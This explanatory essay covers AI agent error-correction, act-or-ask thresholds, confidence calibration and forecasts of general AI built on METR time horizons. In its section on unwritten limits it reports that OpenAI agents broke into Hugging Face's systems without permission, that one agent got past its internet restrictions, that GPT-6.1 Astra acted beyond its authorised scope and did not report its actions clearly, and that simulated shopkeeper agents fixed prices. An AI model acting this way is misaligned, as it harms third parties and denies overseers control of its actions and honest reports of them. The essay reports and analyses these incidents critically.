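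*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used controlled experiments in which models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still fell on longer tasks, partly because a model that could see its own earlier mistakes became more likely to make new ones. This resembles the learning car that drifts towards the kerb. Reinforcement learning can train models to correct such mistakes instead of continuing them.

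Agents repair some errors much more readily than others. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, every agent that ran short of food eventually found some and ate, and most recovered after the software rejected an action. But they left out steps and forgot details when no error message alerted them. Agents may therefore repair most of the errors that the environment reports but few of the rest. A person checking the work at intervals could catch some of the unreported errors, though the checks would take time.

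### When to act and when to ask

Whether that price is worth paying depends on what an error would cost. A system should act alone only if

chance of an unnoticed error × cost of the error < cost of a human check.

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment. There is a 2% chance it has chosen the wrong account, which would cost $10,000, and a person can check for $50. The expected loss from acting alone is 2% of $10,000, or $200, so the agent should ask. It could act alone if the chance of error were below 0.5%, or if the bank could recover enough of the money to bring the loss below $2,500.

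In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule as a threshold. An agent should act if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of check ÷ cost of error). Here the threshold is 1 − 50 ÷ 10,000, or 99.5%. The underlying problem predates language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed how a recognition system should trade errors against cases it declines to decide.

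The simple rule assumes that the person gets the answer right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the best policy doesn't always refer a model's least certain cases to a human expert, because the expert may do no better on them. Asking also helps only if the person has the missing information. A customer can say which of two accounts she meant, but she may not know how a tax rule applies to the payment. Asking early is more useful when a first mistake can't be reversed, since every later step builds on it.

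Applying the rule also requires knowing the chance of error in the individual case. The average error rate isn't enough, as the example of 1,000 payments with 20 errors illustrates. The table assumes that a check always catches an error.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 20 | $200,000 |
| Check everything | $50,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Check the 100 payments the agent doubts most, if they include 18 of the errors | $5,000 | 2 | $25,000 |
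| Check the same number, if the agent's doubts are no better than chance | $5,000 | 18 | $185,000 |

Checking only the payments the agent doubts costs the company half as much as checking every payment, provided the agent doubts the ones it is likely to get wrong. Otherwise, the company would do far better to check every payment.

### Whether agents know when they are likely to be wrong

An agent's confidence should be calibrated, so that the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It should also discriminate between successes and failures by being higher for successes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and states 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its stated confidence to decide which tasks to check.

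In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models judge finished code changes on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model judged changes it had written.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These gaps are probably overestimated, because some of the benchmark's faulty tests reject correct work. About a third of the tasks are broken. In the extreme case where correct work was rejected on every one of them, the gap would nearly close for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but not for Gemini 3 Pro. The models were less overconfident when told to look for bugs than when asked whether the change was correct. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad changes, so the instruction didn't help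 to tell them apart.

It also matters when a model's confidence is measured. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one, where 50% is chance. The average was 85% at the end of a run but no more than 60% halfway through. The models often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about an approach they later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again. That works for a research report, which a person can discard, but it is too late if an agent has already sent a payment.

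Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small model at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated chance of completing the task and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Stating 90% earns 0.99 after a success and 0.19 after a failure. Over many tasks, the agent earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability. In a simulated household, the typical gap between confidence and results fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The agent could then recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail. It was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, so its forecasts would help more with deciding which tasks to assign it than with deciding when to interrupt it.

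Models can also learn the act-or-ask rule itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Some tended to act even when they were right little more than half the time, while others usually asked even when they were right nine times in ten. After training on worked examples, one small model chose correctly almost every time, provided that the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it generated its own estimate and chose correctly about 84% of the time, because it had learned to weigh acting against asking but could not reliably estimate its accuracy.

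Rabanser and colleagues, who give the broadest view of progress, found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may do better. As of mid-2026, an agent's confidence was useful for choosing which of its work to check more closely, but it was weak grounds for leaving the rest unchecked.

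### Limits that nobody wrote down

An agent can also work out correctly how to complete a task but misjudge whether it is allowed to do it that way. Instructions carry many unstated limits, such as not using a stranger's computer to do the job. Listing forbidden actions has the same problem as listing exceptions to the blood pressure guideline, because someone can always think of another.

During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke without permission into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later found similar but less extensive activity on their websites.

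In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model persisted more on hard tasks than its predecessor, but did not meet the company's standards for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users clearly what it had done. It sometimes continued without asking the user, and sometimes used outside services when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing when a task gets hard.

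That trade-off is partly a specification problem. Training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, but a refused connection may be either a fault to work around or a sign that the agent shouldn't have access. A person can usually tell which from the context. A reward for finishing the task is the same in both cases unless somebody has built the difference into the score.

Developers can reverse the list and permit only named tools and sites. The list is then finite, and software can enforce it without relying on the model's judgement. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, describe businesses doing something like this in November, giving agents more abilities while restricting where they may act. But an agent that follows such a list strictly has to stop at every harmless action nobody thought to include. Enforcement can also fail. In September, an OpenAI agent got past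 its internet restrictions, and the company halted training of its most powerful models. A list of tools also doesn't cover misconduct with permitted ones. The simulated shopkeepers that fixed prices were allowed to set prices and send messages.

The act-or-ask rule applies only to actions the agent is already authorised to take. An agent might calculate correctly that using another company's server without permission would do little harm, but it would still have no right to use it.

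### How much to hand over

People who favour more delegation can point out that human decisions are a weak standard. Bolander describes a Danish company that wanted experts to label skin photographs for a system to detect psoriasis. The experts disagreed with one another, and sometimes with themselves when they saw the same picture again. Human drivers in Austin passed stopped school buses thousands of times a year. Requiring human approval may preserve errors that people have stopped noticing.

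People also check a system less carefully as it improves, because they stop looking for mistakes when they rarely find any. Bolander cites two fatal Tesla crashes in which the drivers had come to trust the autopilot so much that they no longer watched the road. In the payment example, a check that catches every error saves an expected $200, but one that catches only a fifth of them saves $40, which is less than the $50 it costs. It still isn't safe to let the agent act alone, because the expected loss without a check is $200. The company needs a better check or a way to reverse payments.

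One reason to delegate less is that a fault in a widely used model can recur in every copy on the same day, whereas a careless clerk's mistakes affect only that clerk's work. Waymo's fault with school buses, for example, could recur in every one of its taxis. Another reason is that the people harmed may have had no part in weighing the risks. A company that counts only its own losses will give too little weight to the harm an error does and let the agent act too often.

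Bolander proposes a stricter test, that AI should replace people only when it is at least as good on every measure, including how well anyone can explain its decisions. This would protect people from systems that do well on average but fail in ways no one can understand. It would also have kept driverless taxis off the road despite the injuries they appear to prevent, for the sake of explanations that human drivers often can't give either. Requiring strong evidence about the most serious kinds of error seems more reasonable than requiring AI to match people on every measure.

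Delegation doesn't have to cover a whole job. A firm could let an agent sort invoices and draft payments, which are easy to correct, but still require a person to approve large transfers to new accounts. To test whether that approval is still needed, the firm could have the agent and a person decide separately for a while and compare the results. If the agent made no errors in 600 such transfers, the firm could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.5%, the point at which a $50 human review stops being worthwhile. The firm would have to repeat the test after a major change to the model, and 600 ordinary transfers might not include any of the kind most likely to go wrong.

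## What the gap means for forecasts of general AI

A firm can decide what to delegate today by testing the agent it has, but people who forecast general AI have to estimate what future agents will be able to do. General AI is roughly a system that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it differently. Most forecasts start from tasks that a program can score, because those have the best record of measurements. The forecaster then has to estimate how much worse AI performs on other intellectual work, and whether that gap is narrowing.

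### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual starting point is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others, it relies on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

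p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

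By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for the existing test to measure well. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people 8 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. These figures are third-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

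METR warns against equating such a horizon with a week of an employee's work. The people it timed were new to each project, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same task. Tasks that a program can score are also tidier than most jobs. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the models it tested in November did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

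### From half the time to four times in five

Few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is often more relevant than the 50% horizon, h. Under Ord's model of a constant risk of failure, an agent's chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). This equals 80% when t is about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon have usually been much lower than a constant risk of failure would predict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about one to eleven. With a constant risk, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of about one to fourteen.

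A low ratio is to be expected if tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, as in Zhao's example of easy and hard tasks. GPT-5's results also suggest that they do.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a forecaster who requires 80% success instead of 50% has to add about six months to the forecast date under the constant-risk ratio, but a year under Opus 4.5's ratio. Higher standards soon require extrapolating the curve beyond the data. Opus 4.5's two horizons would imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is not credible. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

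### How a gap becomes a delay

Suppose an agent's horizon is 40 hours on a benchmark but 2.5 hours on real work, a gap of 16 times, or four doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the real-work horizon will reach 40 hours in about 14 months. If the real-work horizon doubles only every 7.2 months, it will take twice as long, and the benchmark horizon will be much further ahead by then.

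| Months from now | Benchmark | Real work, doubling every 3.6 months | Real work, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 7.2 | 160 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 14.4 | 640 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| 28.8 | 10,240 hours | 640 hours | 40 hours |

If agents improve at the same rate in real work as on the benchmark, their performance in real work stays about 14 months behind. If they improve at the slower rate in real work, the gap doubles every 7.2 months, from a factor of 16 to 32 to 64. A forecaster waiting for agents that can do a working year of 2,000 hours would expect them to reach that level on the benchmark in 20 months. In real work, they would reach it in 35 months at the same rate, or 69 months at the slower one.

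Two people can therefore agree that agents are 16 times worse at real work and still forecast dates almost three years apart, because the forecast depends more on whether the gap is growing than on its size.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI and Google have both released figures on how often their agents finish real research tasks of different lengths. From these figures, Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted in the agents' favour because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolating METR's chart from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

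At a shared doubling time of 3.6 months, gaps of that size would mean delays of only about 19 and 18 months. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap. His more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and Google has published data for only one period, so its data can't be used to measure growth. The measured tasks may also have changed. Researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved. Part of the gap in size also arises because a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. Naam notes estimates that an expert in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave only a factor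 of three or four for other causes.

The success rates in OpenAI's November post allow a rough check on the growth. The following horizons come from fitting METR's curve to the results for March and October 2026, treating 2–4 hour tasks as 3-hour tasks and 4–8 hour tasks as 6-hour tasks.

| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.7 hours | 6 hours | about 4 months |
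| 50% | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | about 19 months |

The tasks that agents sometimes finish seem to have lengthened nearly as fast as METR's trend, while the tasks they finish reliably have hardly lengthened. However, the estimate in the last row is sensitive to small changes in the results, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the doubling time at 80% success would be under 8 months. Naam may be right about reliable work, but OpenAI's data don't support a general claim that progress on real research has been slow.

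METR's trend has weaknesses too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He also points out that the original tasks involved no other agents, seldom limited resources and seldom penalised mistakes. These faults could make METR's time horizons too long without affecting how fast they double. The growth rate would be misleading only if models were improving more slowly at the parts of work the tasks leave out.

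There is some evidence that AI is improving faster at work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. But METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though from different starting levels. Neither finding covers the work that is hardest to check, such as choosing a research question, because nobody has a long series of measurements for it.

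### Forecasters who expect training to be enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, the milestone closer to general AI, will arrive before 2028.

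The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI that surpasses people on many kinds of task | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) | mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers. The December figure, reported in 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, came from the group's model. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a personal median of late 2029 at about that time.

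Part of the change in April came from Kokotajlo's revised judgement of the target. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At a doubling time of four months, that alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) thought it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

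The main reason for the November change was METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their own model, restricted to match that speedup, put it in February 2027.

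These methods give similar results partly because they share inputs. Most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic, where METR's estimate of the acceleration was very uncertain. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs and leave open how much came from AI. The group's forecast requires fast progress on checkable work, and it also assumes that research taste, the skill with the weakest measurements, will keep improving along with everything else.

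### Forecasters who think something is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks more training of the same kind won't be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls language models "not a viable path" to it. He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. His forecast doesn't include a date that anyone could test soon.

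The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he criticises the use of METR's chart as evidence that general AI is approaching, partly because a system that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable for a business to use unchecked. Forecasters can answer this objection by requiring a higher success rate, which makes the forecast date later but does not remove the trend. His larger claim is that the trend cannot continue into open-ended work without a different kind of system.

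Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is less pessimistic about the method. In October 2025 he put general AI about a decade away because, among other faults, agents still couldn't learn continually from experience. He thought researchers could solve these problems but would need years. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Karpathy tried newer coding agents that December and wrote that they were dramatically changing his profession. He had changed his mind about programming, but it isn't clear whether he also changed his forecast for general AI.

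### Forecasters who expect AI to find the missing methods

LeCun and Marcus could be right that current methods are insufficient but wrong about the date. If AI makes checkable research much faster, that research might produce the new methods. Rodriguez describes how each better model could do more of the research, so that the next one arrives sooner. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target for a research system, not a forecast of general AI.

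A better training method would be hard to recognise. A lab can't tell whether it has found a way to train research taste without a test of research taste, and people would have to grade that test.

Testing a method takes far fewer human verdicts than training does. With two methods to compare, 500 research plans from each would almost certainly be enough to detect a rise in experts' approval from 50% to 60%. If each verdict took four hours, 25 experts could finish in about a month. A large company could afford this, but it could not run thousands of such comparisons a day, as it can with coding tests. The approach therefore looks possible, but slower than a simple extrapolation of AI research speed suggests.

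METR found no serious bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms at Anthropic for the next 12 months. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it said that it was not confident in this result and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Panels and forecasting sites

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a site that combines the public's predictions, has two questions. One requires a single system to pass language, exam and video-game tests, and the other adds a two-hour conversation test and the assembly of a model car.

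| Source | Forecast made | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | General AI | about 2035 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | General AI, by the institute's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
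| Experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's dates assume that most of its panellists will agree general AI exists before 2100, and the panel gave that a median chance of 80%. An even chance by 2050 under that assumption is a 40% chance overall, so the experts' overall even-odds date is somewhat later than 2050. Different definitions explain some of the spread in the table, but probably not twenty years of it. The panel and the Metaculus forecasters also answered before METR's two November reports, which would probably lead some of them to choose earlier dates, as they led the AI Futures group to do.

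### Forecasts that have already come due

The AI Futures Project's first scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the project graded progress at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected. At that pace, a development expected after 30 months would take 45. The project moved its forecast for general AI to between 2029 and 2032, but within months the revised forecast looked too slow. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose version of the group's model was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied in November.

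Other forecasters close to the subject erred in the same direction. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer plausible for agents to fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least once and four reliably. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

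Sceptics of the method have also made specific predictions that proved wrong. LeCun said in a 2022 interview that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. The sceptics' doubts about deployment have been more accurate. Observer describes the launch of consumer agents in 2025 as disappointing, and driverless cars mostly missed their promised dates.

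The idea that AI will speed up its own development has the shortest track record. In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced on time that it had met the target, but it used its own definition and measurements.

In these examples, people tended to underestimate AI on tasks that a program can score and overestimate it in whole jobs. The other cases fit this pattern, though a handful of well-known forecasts is a biased sample. The pattern gives some reason to take early dates for automated coding seriously, and to be more doubtful when a forecaster applies the same trend to all white-collar work.

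OpenAI's figures over the next year would be a better test than any of these forecasts. Naam calculated a 16-minute horizon for October 2026. By October 2027, it will be about 2 hours 40 minutes if it doubles every 3.6 months, about 50 minutes if it doubles every 7.2 months, and about 25 minutes if it grows at the rate in the rough calculation above.
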